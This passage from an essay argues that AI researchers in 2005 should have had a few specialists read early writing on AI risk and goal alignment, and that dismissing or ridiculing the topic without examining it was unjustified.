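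The AI researchers of 2005 as a group are harder to excuse. If 5,000 of them each worked 2,000 hours a year, they had 10 million hours between them. Twenty people could have spent ten hours each on the early texts using 0.002% of that time. If these readers had published their reasons, everyone else would have had a better basis for judging the texts than the look of the title page. They might have said that the timetable was absurd and the nanotechnology claims baseless, but that the difficulty of giving a machine the right goals deserved some work. Open Philanthropy's staff counted MIRI's early writing on that difficulty in favour of a grant in 2016.

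A text can therefore deserve to be read even if most people who decline to read it are behaving sensibly. It needs a few competent specialists to read it, and it doesn't much matter which ones, as long as others leave them free to do so. Researchers who laughed at colleagues for showing an interest did more harm than those who had no time, because ridicule made it less likely that any of the 5,000 would volunteer.

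The excuse also got weaker over time. By 2015 a university press had published a clear book on AI risk, and several well-known researchers had said the subject deserved attention, neither of which was true ten years earlier. A researcher who wanted to know whether the arguments had merit could read a few chapters or ask someone who had.

What the researcher said in 2005 matters more than whether she closed the page. She has nothing to retract if she told people that she hadn't read it and probably wouldn't. But if she told her students that the field had looked into the idea and found nothing in it, she was wrong to say so even if AI turns out to be harmless, because hardly anyone had examined it.
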